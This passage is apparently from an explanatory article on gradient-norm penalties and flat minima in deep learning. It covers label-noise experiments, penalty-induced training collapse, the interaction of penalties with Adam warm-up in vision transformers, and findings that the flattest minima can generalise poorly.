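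They also replaced a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones. The penalty raised VGG11's test accuracy from 41.7 to 60.2 per cent, and a residual network's from 53.3 to 58.3. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reached 52.3 per cent with VGG11 and 61.6 with the residual network. Examples with random labels had larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, and the penalty slowed learning on them more. This is close to the mechanism in the theorems, but the penalty also slows learning on correctly labelled examples. All the experiments used images.

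### When penalties hurt

A strong enough gradient penalty can make training converge to a useless network. In the two-weight model with input and target both 1, the gradient is zero at a = b = 0, where the output is 0 for every input. This point is normally a saddle, and training moves away from it. If we add μ‖ḡ‖² to the loss with μ above 0.5, the point becomes a local minimum. Training that starts close to it then converges to it, with a gradient of zero and a loss of 0.5.

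Zhao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with α above 1. The gradient norm suddenly fell to almost zero, and the test error immediately rose. With α = 2, this happened right after training began. The final error rates differed between runs, even though all the gradient norms were close to zero. The best results came with α around 0.7 or 0.8, where the gradients were larger.

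Even a moderate gradient penalty can increase test error when used with an adaptive optimiser. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, trained vision transformers of three sizes using Adam and warm-up, a standard technique that raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The table gives test error rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | No penalty | Penalty from the start | Penalty only after warm-up |
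|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (smallest) | 14.82 | 13.92 | 13.61 |
| ViT-S | 12.07 | 12.40 | 10.68 |
| ViT-B (largest) | 10.83 | 12.36 | 9.42 |

The penalty lowered the gradient norm in every comparison, including the two where it raised the error rate. For ViT-B, the penalty raised the error rate by 1.5 points when applied from the start but lowered it by 1.4 points when postponed. Runs that phased in or postponed the penalty ended with nearly the same gradient norms but different error rates.

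The 2024 paper attributes the harm to Adam's running averages. If gradients shrink quickly at the start of training, the averages become unreliable, and so do the step sizes. The supporting calculation assumes that gradients are independent Gaussian variables whose variance shrinks exponentially. Without warm-up, the penalty improved every network, but removing warm-up also made ViT-B's error rate much higher (16.11 per cent with the penalty and 18.72 per cent without it).

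The best time to start a penalty therefore seems to depend on the optimiser. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' SGD experiments, starting the penalty too late lost most of the benefit, while these Adam runs did best with no penalty during warm-up.

### The flattest regions

Gradient penalties and SAM are meant to steer training towards flat minima, but flatness does not guarantee good predictions. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves this for convex problems in which ordinary gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise optimally. In some of these problems, a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent reaches a flat minimum that does worse on new data than the solutions found by ordinary methods. SAM can also do worse, and may not reach a flat minimum. These are worst cases, so they don't contradict SAM's gains on images. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*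 (2025) argues that sharpness partly reflects how complex the learned function is, and that flatter is not always better.

Galli, Fox and colleagues (*Flatland*, ICML 2026) found that training can fail in the flattest regions. They used full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images at a time, across six architectures and four datasets. At each step, their method doubles or halves the step size to find roughly the largest one that still lets training converge.

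They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and prove that it cannot fall below a fixed value. With K classes and mean squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each final-layer bias is always 2/K. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least 2/K, or 0.2 when there are ten classes, whatever the other weights are.

Some runs reached this minimum within about 100 steps and stayed there. The gradients of the hidden layers dropped to around 0.0001, while the final layer's biases kept changing. Training accuracy was no better than guessing. For ten classes, the loss was about 0.09, the value for a network that always outputs 0.1 for every class. The points were saddles, since the Hessian also had negative eigenvalues.

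These runs are compatible with the theory, because a network that ignores its input has almost no generalisation gap, just like an untrained one.

Galli and colleagues fixed the failed runs by keeping the step size below K. Gradient descent with step size η tends to hold the sharpness near or below 2/η, so a step size of K pushes it down to the minimum of 2/K, while smaller steps allow slightly sharper regions. With this limit, a 34-layer residual network trained on SVHN reached a low training loss and a higher test accuracy than before, and its sharpness stayed just above the minimum. They saw similar failures with SGD, vision transformers and cross-entropy loss.

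*When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, stresses that the result does not make flatness unimportant. Galli and colleagues do not yet know why large steps reach these saddle points so easily. They also say the gains in test accuracy need to be confirmed on larger training sets.
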